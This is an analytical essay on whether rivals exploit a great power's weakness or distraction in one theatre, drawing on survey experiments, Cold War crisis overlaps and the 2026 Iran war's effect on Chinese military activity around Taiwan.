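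Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, divide the usual claim that weakness in one theatre invites a challenge in another into three steps: a new challenger revises its view of the defender, applies that view to a different crisis, and changes what it wants to do. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they ran an experiment in China that gave respondents different accounts of the American response. An account of a weak response lowered respondents' view of American resolve, as Truman would have predicted, but did not change their attitudes towards Taiwan or increase support for a challenge there.

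Other Chinese respondents did change their minds about Taiwan when they read about Ukraine. For *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024) surveyed 4,008 people in June 2022 and 3,193 a year later. Some read a state news agency's report on the invasion, while a comparison group read about a Chinese festival. The report modestly raised support for using force in general and against Taiwan. Adding news of Western military help for Ukraine reduced the effect, especially on support for an outright invasion, but did little to reduce support for milder military pressure.

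Aksoy and colleagues found that the invasion made respondents more optimistic about military success and more pessimistic about peaceful solutions. Respondents could have shifted in both ways without thinking less of American resolve. News of Western weapons could also have discouraged people by making war look harder to win. The experiment therefore supports a link between theatres, but does not clearly show that the defender's reputation explains it.

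### Survey respondents and officials

All of these designs can show that a piece of information changes what people say they believe. But a few officials would decide whether to attack or defend Taiwan, and they have intelligence reports, time to argue and a great deal to lose. Aksoy and colleagues argue that Chinese leaders face public pressure over the use of force, which is a reason to study citizens, but citizens' views are only indirect evidence of whether leaders would order an invasion.

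Joshua Kertzer compared 162 effects from 48 pairs of experiments, each run on both elites and the public. Goldfien and colleagues report that the size and direction of the effects were statistically indistinguishable between the two groups 88% of the time. This makes it harder to dismiss the surveys on the grounds that ordinary people took them. But elite samples are usually small, which makes real differences easy to miss, and the elites were answering a questionnaire with nothing at stake.

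Officials rarely judge a rival alone, so Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two co-authors ran a large experiment on groups. According to Chubb and colleagues' summary, groups tended to credit adversaries with more resolve than individuals did. If committees behave this way in real crises, a retreat may damage a rival's reputation for resolve less among cabinet members deliberating together than surveys of individuals suggest.

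Real officials sometimes use the kinds of evidence given to participants in the experiments. Jerrold Post, who had profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, told Congress in 1990 that Saddam Hussein's execution of a fellow plotter showed how he treated commitments. American diplomats noted that Khrushchev lacked Stalin's arbitrary control, which is the sort of detail that Renshon and colleagues varied in their stories. But officials had to find these facts among thousands of others, while a survey puts them in front of the reader, which probably exaggerates their effect. Renshon and colleagues accept that the size of real-world effects is uncertain and are more confident about their direction.

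### A climb-down on chip exports

Suppose a government restricts sales of advanced chips to a rival, then gives way when the rival retaliates by withholding minerals. Whether anyone should now doubt that government's willingness to fight has to be inferred from the theory, because none of these experiments included a dispute over exports.

Cost similarity is low but not zero. By holding out, the government would have lost sales, supplies and the goodwill of its own companies, but nobody would have died. A war between two large trading partners would also cut off supplies. A government that could not stand three months of mineral shortages has therefore revealed something about how it would cope with a blockade, though very little about how it would react to losing a ship and its crew.

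Salience could be high if the government believed that chips would decide who leads in AI. The government would then be less likely to be posturing, and its retreat would be good evidence of how much economic pain it will bear for that goal. But high salience doesn't make up for the costs being unrelated. The last row of the table is a fair guess at this case. In that row, a retreat lowers the believed probability that the defender will fight from 30% to 28%.

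The closest experimental results also suggest a small effect. In the Arcadian study, refusing to compromise on a domestic policy, the closest match to a long economic dispute, had about a quarter of the effect of fighting in a crisis. Among the Chinese respondents, news of Western economic penalties on Russia offset the rise in support for force only slightly, and news of military aid offset it more. The result for penalties is indirect evidence because it tested economic firmness rather than retreat.

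People may not separate economic resolve from military resolve as much as the theory says they should. In 2022 Chubb and colleagues asked 13,051 people in 11 countries and territories around China to imagine a deadly accidental clash with Chinese forces. China has punished many trading partners in recent years but has fought no major war for decades, so the researchers expected people who judge by past behaviour to rate its economic resolve higher. On average, respondents put the chance of serious economic punishment at 64.4% and the chance of military force at 64.2%. Those who disliked China thought it more resolved. The survey was not a randomised experiment, but it suggests many people answer from a general impression of a country. Backing down over chips could damage that impression even if it is almost no evidence of whether a country would fight.

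The reason for the climb-down also matters. If the government sold the chips to get something it wanted more, it made a bargain, and the rival has learned what the government will accept in exchange for chips. If it concluded that the restrictions weren't working, it gave up little by dropping them. In either case, the rival gains computing power for training and running AI models, regardless of what anyone concludes about resolve.

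## Historical crises that overlapped in time

A revolt broke out in Budapest on 23 October 1956. Eight days later British and French aircraft began bombing Egypt, and four days after that the Soviet army crushed the revolt. Pairs of events like these are the usual evidence that rivals strike when a great power's forces are busy elsewhere.

A task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines opportunistic aggression as an attack on the United States or one of its allies while they are already fighting someone else (Allison, 2024, *Understanding Opportunistic Aggression in the Twenty-First Century*). The definition is useful for planners, who have to deal with a second attack whatever caused it. But it includes attacks that would have happened anyway, and it leaves out Hungary, which was not a Western ally. To find out whether the distraction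 mattered, one also has to know what the attacker was thinking.

### Korea and Europe, 1950–1953

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would attack in Europe while their small army was occupied in Asia. *Opportunistic Aggression in the Past and Lessons for Today* (Costlow, 2025) collects their warnings. Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Truman that he could not send the necessary forces to Korea without either mobilising at home or failing to meet commitments elsewhere. Maxwell Taylor, the American commander in Berlin, called the city's defence militarily untenable. Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, opposed bombing China because the losses would leave his service unable for two years to respond to a conflict in Europe.

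Truman gave Europe priority over Korea. He sent most of the newly trained troops to Europe and accepted a limited war in Korea, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in December 1950 to urge him to keep Europe first. The shortfall in American forces in Europe was therefore greatest in the first months of the war, and American strength there grew from 1951. The war also led Mao Zedong to put off the invasion of Taiwan he had been preparing, because Truman ordered the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait two days after North Korea's invasion of the South.

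In August 1950 Klement Gottwald, the Czechoslovak communist leader, questioned the Soviet boycott of the United Nations Security Council, which had allowed the council to back South Korea in the Korean War. Stalin (1950), in *Letter from Filipov [Stalin] to Soviet Ambassador in Prague* replied under a cover name that the United States was "presently distracted from Europe in the Far East" and that this undoubtedly helped the Soviet side. He added that if China also entered the war, the Americans would overextend themselves and be unable to fight a third world war in the near future, which would give him time to strengthen socialism in Europe.

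In the letter, Stalin did not mention attacking anyone in Europe. The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* takes the letter as evidence that Europe remained his priority and that he welcomed Korea as a drain on American resources. But he was also defending a boycott that had let the Americans fight under the UN flag, so he had good reason to present the result as planned. In October, he encouraged Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, to keep fighting by telling him that the United States was unable to fight a "big war".

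According to notes from a meeting in Moscow in January 1951, Stalin told East European leaders to build large armies during the two or three years in which he expected the Americans to be stuck in Asia. Historians disagree about whether he meant those armies for an attack. The Soviet record therefore shows that he clearly saw the opportunity and decided to use it for rearmament, at least at first.

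Costlow's evidence shows that fear of a second front limited American military options in the Korean War, even though no second front appeared. But because the evidence is almost entirely American, it can't establish that sending troops to Europe prevented a Soviet attack.

### Suez and Hungary, 1956

Notes survive from the meetings of the Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, where Soviet leaders made their decision on Hungary. Vladimir Malin, a senior party official, took them.

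The first Soviet troops entered Budapest on 24 October and made matters worse. On 28 October, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of the notes, Khrushchev wanted a ceasefire and a troop withdrawal, and hoped to avoid the kind of trouble Britain and France had got into over Egypt. Israel attacked Egypt the next day under a secret plan with Britain and France. On 30 October the Presidium agreed to negotiate and, if necessary, to withdraw all Soviet troops from Hungary. It reversed itself on 31 October, the day the Anglo-French bombing began, and the full invasion followed on 4 November.

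In Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956), Khrushchev argues at the decisive meeting that if the Soviet Union left Hungary, the Americans, British and French would "perceive it as weakness on our part", go on the offensive, and add Hungary to Egypt. Truman had made the same argument about Korea from the American side. Early reports had made the attack on Egypt look like a success, and Khrushchev assumed that Washington supported it. Because he thought the West was winning, he had little reason to expect it to be too busy to react. His reasoning was therefore nearly the opposite of opportunism, although the timing looks opportunistic.

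The Presidium had already decided to invade Hungary when Khrushchev said in early November 1956 that the moment was favourable because the British and French were bogged down at Suez. Presidium notes from 4 November, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, list more active help for Egypt among the next tasks. Soviet tanks were in Budapest by then. The following day Moscow threatened Britain and France with rockets, but it sent no forces to the Middle East.

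Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds on 31 October. A mob had stormed the Budapest party headquarters and killed people who had surrendered, unrest seemed to be spreading to other communist states, and the Hungarian prime minister, Imre Nagy, had told Soviet envoys that he wanted to leave the Warsaw Pact. In *Sixty Years On*, the historian Csaba Békés thinks it fairly certain that Moscow would have followed a similar policy without Suez. Some of his colleagues believe that the Presidium was briefly ready to let Hungary go on 30 October. He replies that the Presidium offered withdrawal only if Hungary kept communist rule and stayed in the Soviet bloc, conditions that no Hungarian government could have met by then.

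Békés compares Hungary in 1956 with Czechoslovakia in 1968, when the Western allies had no quarrel like the one over Suez and still did nothing about a Soviet invasion. The comparison is evidence that the allies' split did not cause their inaction in 1956. It is weaker evidence against diversion, because the United States had about half a million troops in Vietnam in August 1968. His better argument is that Washington could not have intervened in Eastern Europe in either year without risking a world war. No Western army was going to save Budapest, so Suez could not have diverted one, and at most it made the Soviet invasion happen sooner.

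### Lebanon and the Taiwan Strait, 1958

American marines landed in Lebanon on 15 July 1958, the day after officers in nearby Iraq overthrew a pro-Western king. The force grew to about 14,000. On 23 August, China began shelling Jinmen (also called Quemoy), a Taiwanese-held island just off the mainland.

Mao linked the two crises himself. According to Chinese memoirs and military histories, he told his commanders in mid-July that Arabs needed practical as well as moral support, and that shelling the islands would pin the Americans down. An opportunist would have wanted the United States to stay away, but Mao was trying to draw it in. His other aims included testing how far the United States would go to defend the islands and rousing the public for the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of rapid industrialisation.

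Mao's delay fits neither motive well. He first planned to open fire in late July, then postponed for about a month. By then, Lebanon's parliament had elected a new president and the emergency there was fading. The Americans moved the aircraft carrier *Essex* from the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal to Taiwan, so forces diverted to Lebanon were available again within weeks. China did not try to land on the islands.

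### Cuba, Berlin and the Himalayas, 1962

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October.

Throughout the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers worried about West Berlin, which Soviet and East German forces surrounded. *Deterring the New Pacing Threats* (Costlow 2025) describes how they chose what they saw as a less escalatory response in Cuba, partly to avoid giving Khrushchev a pretext to act in Berlin. Allies pressed them in both directions, since decisive action in Cuba might either deter a move against the city or provoke one. Khrushchev did not move against Berlin. His aide Oleg Troyanovsky recalled that when a Soviet diplomat suggested answering the blockade with pressure on the city, Khrushchev replied sharply that they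 were trying to get out of one adventure and did not need another. Troyanovsky's memoir was written decades later, but this account is consistent with what Khrushchev did. Berlin was an unusual second front because the United States would have faced the same opponent in both places.

China's attack on India fits the theory more closely. It began on 20 October, during the missile crisis, and ended with a Chinese ceasefire on 21 November. Yet Chinese leaders had decided to launch a large attack by the middle of October, before Kennedy saw the photographs of the missiles. Their stated reasons were Indian outposts in disputed territory and Indian policy on Tibet. Some historians suspect that Khrushchev had hinted to Chinese diplomats about what was going to happen in Cuba, but no published document shows that Beijing timed the attack around this. China also launched its second and more damaging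 offensive in mid-November, more than two weeks after Khrushchev backed down. By then the United States was flying weapons to India.

The overlap between the Cuban missile crisis and the Sino-Indian War in 1962 may have affected the war more through Soviet policy than through American policy. The Soviet Union had been friendly to India and had agreed to sell it fighter aircraft. But Khrushchev wanted Chinese support during the missile crisis, and on 25 October *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, backed China's terms for ending the war. The paper returned to a more neutral line after the danger had passed. Any benefit to China from the overlap was probably limited to about ten days of Soviet goodwill.

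### Vietnam and the *Pueblo*, 1968

North Korean forces seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, on 23 January 1968. They killed one of the crew and held the other 82 for eleven months. Communist forces in Vietnam had begun a siege of the American base at Khe Sanh two days earlier, and they launched the Tet Offensive a week after the seizure. Many officials in Washington assumed that somebody had coordinated the three events.

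Some evidence supports a looser connection between the Korean crisis and the war in Vietnam. In 1966 Kim Il Sung publicly called for blows against the Americans on every front, to disperse their forces and so help Vietnam. Armed incidents along the border between the two Koreas then rose roughly tenfold in a year. South Korea had also sent about 50,000 soldiers to Vietnam. Two days before the seizure of the USS Pueblo, North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korea's president.

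No North Korean order or discussion has surfaced that explains why the *Pueblo* in particular was seized. Soviet-bloc records suggest that the seizure surprised Moscow, which then pressed Kim to avoid a war. The main reasons nobody rescued the ship were that it had no escort and that the few American fighters in South Korea were set up to carry nuclear bombs. Vietnam was at most a secondary reason. After the seizure, the United States sent the carrier *Enterprise*, which had been heading for Vietnam, to the Sea of Japan. Kim had called for this kind of dispersal of American forces, but it lasted only weeks.

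| Overlap | Action taken | Action feared but not taken | Is the motive documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea and Europe, 1950–53 | None | Soviet attack on Western Europe or Berlin | Partly. Stalin valued the distraction, as time to build strength |
| Suez and Hungary, 1956 | Soviet invasion of Hungary | Soviet forces in Egypt | Yes. Fear of looking weak |
| Lebanon and Taiwan, 1958 | Chinese shelling of Jinmen | Chinese landing | Partly. Mao spoke of pinning the Americans down |
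| Cuba and Berlin, 1962 | None | Soviet move on West Berlin | Partly. An aide recalled Khrushchev refusing |
| Cuba and India, 1962 | Chinese attack on India | Advance deep into Assam | Border motives, yes. Timing, no |
| Vietnam and Korea, 1968 | Seizure of the *Pueblo* | Second Korean War | No. Only a general call to disperse American forces |

### The wars in which nobody opened a second front

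Four of the six rows contain an attack, but the rows are not a fair sample of overlapping crises. People remember an overlap when an attack followed, or when a government was badly frightened that one would. More cases could easily be added, but overlap alone does not show opportunism. Chinese troops marched into eastern Tibet in October 1950, while the Americans were fighting in Korea, but Mao had ordered preparations in January, five months before the Korean War began.

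The United States has been at war so often that coincidences between its wars and attacks elsewhere are close to inevitable. Counting Korea, Vietnam, the 1991 Gulf War, Afghanistan and Iraq, it was fighting a substantial war in 35 of the 72 calendar years from 1950 to 2021. If five attacks were scattered at random over that period, an average of 2.4 would fall in an American war year, and the chance that at least one would is 96%. Two or three coincidences are therefore roughly what chance alone would produce, and including short crises such as Suez, Lebanon and Cuba would raise the expected number.

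The crises listed above have to be weighed against long periods in which the United States was at war in one theatre and little happened in others. The United States fought in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, with more than half a million troops there at the peak. During that war, the Soviet Union did not move against West Berlin, and in 1971 it signed an agreement that made access to the city more secure. China sent hundreds of thousands of support troops to North Vietnam but did not attack Taiwan. The United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq in late 2007 and about 100,000 in Afghanistan in 2011, and China did not attack Taiwan in those years either.

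No rival great power used a war in one theatre to attack an American ally in another. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and took Crimea in 2014, but neither Georgia nor Ukraine was an American ally. North Korea, which is not a great power, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, killing 31 people, and in 2010 it sank a South Korean warship and shelled a South Korean island. All three acts meet the CSIS task force's definition, but North Korea has also attacked South Koreans and Americans in years when the United States was at peace.

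These non-events are evidence against a large distraction effect, but a tripled risk of attack could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose the chance of such an attack is normally 2% a year. If American wars make no difference, the probability of 35 war years passing without one is 49%. If war triples the risk to 6% a year, that probability is still 11%. The absence of attacks is therefore about four times as likely if distraction has no effect as it is if distraction triples the risk. Even this ratio overstates the evidence, because the years of a single war are hardly independent tests. A better test is to compare rates of attack in war years and peace years. Kim and James did this for disputes of all sizes and found no consistent overall difference.

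Rivals may also have stayed quiet because the United States still had enough forces left to stop them. Allison makes this point about Iraq and Afghanistan. For decades after the Cold War, American planners sized their forces for two regional wars at once. They dropped that standard only in 2018, when they decided that one war against China or Russia would take most of what they had. Counterinsurgency also uses infantry, helicopters and money, but leaves most submarines and anti-ship missiles available. In a series of 24 war games on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that Allison cites, the United States typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. It would probably run out of long-range precision munitions in less than a week. No American war since 1945 has depleted the country's forces and munitions like that, so the quiet of 2007 is weak evidence that Russia would stay quiet during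 a war over Taiwan.

### How analysts assess the risk now

Three recent studies try to work out when a second attack would become likely. The CSIS task force names four factors, all of which depend on a rival's perceptions: capability, will, the strength of alliances, and signalling. It notes that even a winning campaign can embolden a rival if it uses up scarce munitions. A long stalemate or a tired public would appear to weaken will. Moving equipment out of South Korea over Seoul's objections would damage alliances more than moving it with Seoul's consent. A threat meant to frighten one opponent may look quite different to another.

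The task force thinks the problem also depends on who the first opponent is. In a war with a weaker state, like the one the United States chose to fight with Iran in 2026, it should hold back the weapons it would need against China, but commanders fighting the war will push for everything they can get. In a war with China or Russia, it could hold back very little and would have to rely on allies or on nuclear threats against the other great power. CSIS says it paid for the report from its general funds, without direct sponsorship.

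Kendall-Taylor, Townsend and colleagues (2025) set out a more specific scenario in *Understanding Russia’s Calculus on Opportunistic Aggression in Europe*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. In their scenario, China blockades Taiwan in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended and Russia has had time to rebuild at least part of its army. They chose a blockade over an invasion to show that even a milder crisis would pull American forces towards Asia.

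Land forces matter most in Europe and ships and aircraft matter most around Taiwan, which limits how much the two theatres compete for forces. But both need air defence, surveillance, transport aircraft, tankers and long-range missiles, all of which are scarce. In Kendall-Taylor and colleagues' account, Russia would attack only if it saw gaps in these capabilities, expected Washington to want calm in Europe, and believed that European rearmament would soon end its opportunity. They suggest that it might then seize a small piece of territory, perhaps the Norwegian islands of Svalbard or the Estonian border town of Narva, and dare NATO to take it back. They think Russia is more likely to start with further sabotage of undersea cables, and name Moldova, which is outside NATO, as an easier target.

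The study rests on two workshops, interviews and a review of earlier work. Its conclusions about what Moscow would think are guesses by Western experts. The Russia Strategic Initiative, part of US European Command, paid for the study, and that command would lose forces in the scenario. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control. These limits don't make the list of shortages wrong, and readers can check it against inventories, but the claim that Russia would see a "golden opportunity" is much harder to check.

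Costlow works at the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), which has long favoured larger American nuclear forces, and the Sarah Scaife Foundation, a conservative funder, supported his longer study. He sees four dangers. Rivals may think that a favourable local balance and America's many obligations give them a chance to attack. The United States may have to choose between groups of allies, may have to rely more on nuclear weapons, and may adopt riskier plans to finish the first war quickly. Only the first danger explains why anyone would attack. The other three are consequences for the United States, and they lead him to recommend more warheads on missiles, at least four extra ballistic-missile submarines and new nuclear weapons for regional use.

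For evidence from the other side, he cites a study of Chinese military writings, which found that leaders may use a crisis to pursue goals that had earlier seemed to require too much sacrifice. That passage is about crises in general and doesn't mention an American war in another region. His Korean case also fits poorly with his main recommendation, because Truman dealt with the danger in Europe mainly by sending soldiers there and limiting his aims in Korea, though he moved bombers too.

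### Opportunism and coordination

Overlap in time can show that a rival had an opening and, in a well-documented case, that the rival saw it, as Stalin did. Concluding that the rival attacked because the great power was busy requires some evidence that the rival would otherwise have waited, such as an earlier plan with a later date or an adviser's argument that the chance would soon pass. No such document has emerged for any of the cases from 1950 to 1968.

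Coordination is a separate claim from opportunism and needs its own evidence. An opportunist reacts to a crisis that somebody else began, whereas coordinating states agree on both moves beforehand, as Britain, France and Israel did over Egypt in 1956. Such agreements should leave evidence of meetings, messages or shared timetables. Communist allies coordinated surprisingly poorly during the Cold War. Khrushchev visited Beijing three weeks before the shelling of Jinmen in 1958, and Mao seems not to have told him that it was coming. In 1968 North Korea did not keep Moscow informed about its seizure of the USS *Pueblo*.

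China and Russia cooperate far more today. Allison lists joint naval exercises since 2012, joint bomber patrols since 2019 and Russian uranium for Chinese reactors, and notes that North Korea has sold Russia shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine. These ties would make coordination easier, but exercises and arms sales fall far short of an agreement to start two wars. Rivals could also cooperate without a second war. The task force suggests that one might pretend to prepare an attack to draw American forces away from where the other intends to strike.

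Keeping forces in the second theatre helps a defender against both an opportunist and partners who have agreed to strike on the same day. Ending the first war quickly helps against the opportunist but much less against the partners.

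## The 2026 Iran war and Chinese pressure on Taiwan

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and over the next nine months Washington sent warships, marines and missiles from the western Pacific to the Middle East. American planners worry that China, which claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, could exploit this kind of opening. The war is in one respect a better test of crisis linkage than the Cold War overlaps, because Taiwan's defence ministry publishes daily counts of the Chinese aircraft and ships it detects around the island. Chinese flights fell by about half in the first six months of 2026, while detections of coast guard and other government ships rose.

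### From air war to blockade

The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel and on American bases in the Gulf, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. After 39 days of heavy bombing, the two sides agreed on 7 April to a two-week ceasefire, which Donald Trump extended indefinitely on 21 April, according to WTOP's *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026).

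The ceasefire was never complete. The United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April. In June Iran fired on Israel again, and the United States struck Iran after accusing it of shooting down an army helicopter, as Business Standard's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026) recounts. Trump signed a 60-day interim agreement on 17 June and lifted the blockade the next day, but the truce broke down within three weeks. After attacks on three ships in the strait on 7 July, the United States bombed dozens of targets in Iran and resumed the blockade a week later. The interim agreement lapsed on 17 August, and Hindustan Times' *Six months after first strikes* reported no successor deal and no date for talks.

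The end of the main bombing campaign in April did not free the forces involved. *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*, a Russian report in Эксперт, cites a US Naval Institute count of 20 American warships near Iran on 1 December, including two aircraft carriers. Trump had called the war "militarily, effectively over" on 9 November, but the US blockade was still in force on 4 December, ships were still being attacked near the strait, and Iran was refusing to reopen it until Washington met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

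The war is a poor test of credibility spillover because officials in Beijing could have read it as evidence of American resolve or of its limits. The United States started the war and killed an enemy head of state, which suggests a high willingness to fight, but it then failed to reopen the strait, and in August Trump called off a planned assault. The war is a much better test of diversion of force, because the United States undoubtedly diverted ships and missiles to it.

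### What left the Pacific

The United States moved some ships to the Middle East before the first strike. By February about 40% of the American navy's operational ships were around the region, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Japan Today. They included the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* and at least six destroyers from ports in California, Hawaii and Japan. The only American carrier in Asia, the *George Washington*, was undergoing maintenance in Yokosuka, Japan, when the war began.

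About 2,200 marines and three ships left Japan in early March and helped enforce the blockade. They returned on 22 July, according to Ceder's *Thousands of Marines, sailors back in Japan after deploying for Iran war* (2026). In mid-August the carrier *George Washington* departed to relieve the *Lincoln*, leaving no American carrier in the western Pacific, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. pulls last aircraft carrier from Asia* (2026). The *George Washington* was back under Pacific Fleet control in November, according to WFTV's *US military returns to 2 aircraft carriers in the Middle East* (2026). An American official quoted in Newsbeast's *Στα «κάγκελα» οι Ασιάτες σύμμαχοι των ΗΠΑ* said that more than 30 ships meant for the Pacific had gone to the Middle East.

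The US Army's THAAD launchers in South Korea, used to shoot down ballistic missiles, seem to have gone no further than an air base south of Seoul during the war, and all six had returned to their usual site by 21 June, as The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026) reports. In March, American and Korean media had said that the army was moving parts of the THAAD battery to the Middle East. President Lee Jae Myung objected but acknowledged that he could not prevent it, according to Military Times' *Iran war may force US to shift missile defenses from South Korea* (2026). Some interceptors, the missiles that the launchers fire, may have left the country. In April the American commander in Korea told the Senate that the system was still there but that munitions were "waiting to move", without saying what kind or how many.

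Ships can sail back, but fired missiles have to be replaced. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, used CSIS estimates of what American forces fired in the 39-day campaign. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) gives these figures:

| Weapon | Estimated number fired | Share of pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|
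| Patriot interceptors | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% |
| THAAD interceptors | 190–290 | 53–81% |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | At least 1,000 | About a third |
| Precision Strike Missiles | Not given | About 45% |

The THAAD percentages are based on an estimated stock of 360 and are the least certain numbers in the table. A later CSIS estimate, reported in Jewish Insider's *As Iran war depletes U.S. missile stocks* (2026), covers a longer period, from February to July. It puts Patriot use higher, at about 65%, but gives THAAD use as only "at least 38%". The Pentagon doesn't publish its inventories, so outsiders can't settle the difference.

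Replacement will be slow. The Pentagon bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade, according to CBN News' *America Is Armed for Today. Will It Be Ready for Tomorrow?*, so the war used up more than eleven years of purchases in under six weeks. New contracts should speed up production, but the IISS expects the most depleted stocks to take at least three years to recover.

### What the Taiwanese counts show

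Chinese military flights around Taiwan stopped at about the time the war started. In early March, The Straits Times' *Number of Chinese military flights around Taiwan falls* (2026) reported no flights since 27 February, the day before the first strikes. A researcher called the six-day lull unprecedented, since earlier pauses had been shorter and usually coincided with typhoons or holidays. Large-scale flights had resumed by 17 March, when Taiwan's defence ministry counted 36 aircraft.

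Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped*, counted 1,334 aircraft near Taiwan in the first half of 2026, less than half as many as a year earlier. UDN's *中共擾台軍機減半 南華早報：因美中關係改善* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the same tally, gives the earlier figure as 2,762. It also reports 38 days with no aircraft, up from six in the first half of 2025. China held no large exercise around the island in those six months, the first time this had happened since 2022.

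Monthly figures allow a closer comparison with American movements. The table uses figures from the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research group at George Mason University, reported in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Chinese flights | The war and American forces |
|---|---|---|
| January | 270 | Ships gathering near Iran |
| February | 190 | War begins on the 28th |
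| March | 173 | Heavy bombing; marines leave Japan |
| April | 229 | Ceasefire, then blockade |
| May | 274 | Blockade |
| June | 208 | Interim agreement; blockade lifted |
| July | 260 | Ceasefire fails; marines return to Japan |
| August | 173 | Last carrier leaves the western Pacific |
| September | 255 | Carrier away |
| October | 232 | Carrier away |
| November | 294 | Carrier returns |

China made the fewest flights near Taiwan that year in March, when the marines left, and August, when the carrier left. It made the most in November, when the U.S. Navy announced that the carrier was back. These monthly totals don't show that Chinese commanders were timing flights to exploit American absences.

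Zhang's article calls the aircraft fighter jets, but the ministry also counts drones, tankers, helicopters and other military aircraft. Not every flight entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a large area extending well beyond its airspace in which Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves. In November, 202 of the 294 flights did. The Straits Times says 460 aircraft entered the zone in January and February, but that number equals Connell's total for all flights in those two months. Connell's first six months add up to 1,344 flights, ten more than Zhang's total, a negligible difference.

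The ministry counted 49 aircraft on 2 November, the most on any day of 2026, but it had counted 153 in one day during a Chinese exercise in October 2024. None of the 49 took part in an announced "joint combat readiness patrol", in which Chinese aircraft operate with warships, and the ministry reported no crossings of the median line, the informal boundary down the middle of the strait. The total for the month was still 27% lower than in November 2025.

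At sea the trend went the other way. UDN reports 252 detections of coast guard, survey and other official ships in the first half of 2026, up from 152 a year earlier. These are detections rather than different ships, so one ship that stays near Taiwan for several days can be counted several times. *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports 165 detections in October, the most in any month of the year. There were 79 in November.

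Taiwan's coast guard keeps a separate count of Chinese government ships entering restricted waters or patrolling in areas it considers its own. It had recorded 72 incursions by the end of November. A formation of four ships counts as one incursion, so this number isn't directly comparable with the ministry's.

### Why the fall in flights proves little

Flights were already falling before the war. The 460 in January and February were 46.5% fewer than in the same months of 2025, which implies about 860 that year. Subtracting the January and February figures from the half-year totals leaves about 880 flights for March to June 2026, against about 1,900 a year earlier, a drop of 54%. If flights had stayed 46.5% below the previous year's level, there would have been about 140 more over those four months. The war can explain at most a small part of the fall, and the lull in early March accounts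 for some of that part.

Diplomacy fits the timing at least as well. In early March, Trump was expected to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the end of the month, and two Taiwanese officials told Reuters that Beijing might be reducing visible pressure to improve the atmosphere. The leaders later met in Beijing. Flights also averaged only four a day from 14 to 20 November, when China was hosting a meeting of Asia-Pacific governments in Shenzhen.

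Xi was also removing his own commanders. By July, only two of the seven members of the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces, remained in their posts. Su Tzu-yun, a researcher at a Taiwanese military think tank, thought this purge could be the main reason for the lull, because it had disrupted the command structure. China's leaders could have seen an opportunity that the purge prevented them from exploiting, in which case the lull would be weak evidence of how China would behave with a stable command.

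Another possible reason is Taiwanese politics. In April Xi met Cheng Li-wun, the leader of Taiwan's main opposition party, the Kuomintang. Beijing then announced ten measures to encourage economic exchange. Frequent military flights would have made it harder for the Kuomintang to present China as a reasonable partner.

A more speculative explanation is that China's air force flew less to save fuel. American action against Venezuela and Iran threatened two of China's sources of cheap oil, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised prices for everyone. But Chinese warships and coast guard vessels kept sailing, and the drop in flights began before the strait closed.

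Some flights may have moved farther from Taiwan. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese military commentator, said that more training now takes place far out at sea. In November Taiwan's defence minister said that a group led by the Chinese carrier *Liaoning* had practised "area denial", or keeping an opponent's forces out, in the western Pacific. Counts of aircraft close to Taiwan would miss much of this activity. Such a shift could mean that China was preparing for a war with the United States even as it flew less near the island.

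All these explanations could be partly true, and we can't tell from only one war how much each contributed. The absence of an attack on Taiwan is even less informative, as it was in earlier American wars. If the Iran war had tripled the chance of an attack over nine months from 1% to 3%, the chance of no attack would still have been 97%. A starting figure as low as 1% is reasonable because American intelligence agencies reported in March that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027.

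### What opportunism short of war would look like

China could exploit the war without invading Taiwan. It could inspect cargo ships bound for the island, close areas of sea for live firing, or start regular patrols in waters it had previously left alone. It could also restrict access to Kinmen (Jinmen), which Mao shelled in 1958. Each step would be too small to justify a war, but enough of them would give China control of new waters. The absence of American forces could make these steps safer by reducing the risk of escalation.

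If that were happening, pressure should rise after American forces leave, especially where those forces would have made a difference, and fall when they return. The official-ship figures partly fit this pattern. UDN dates the sharp increase to June, when the marines were still away. October, when the carrier was gone, had more detections than the whole first half of 2025, and the number fell by half in November, when the carrier returned.

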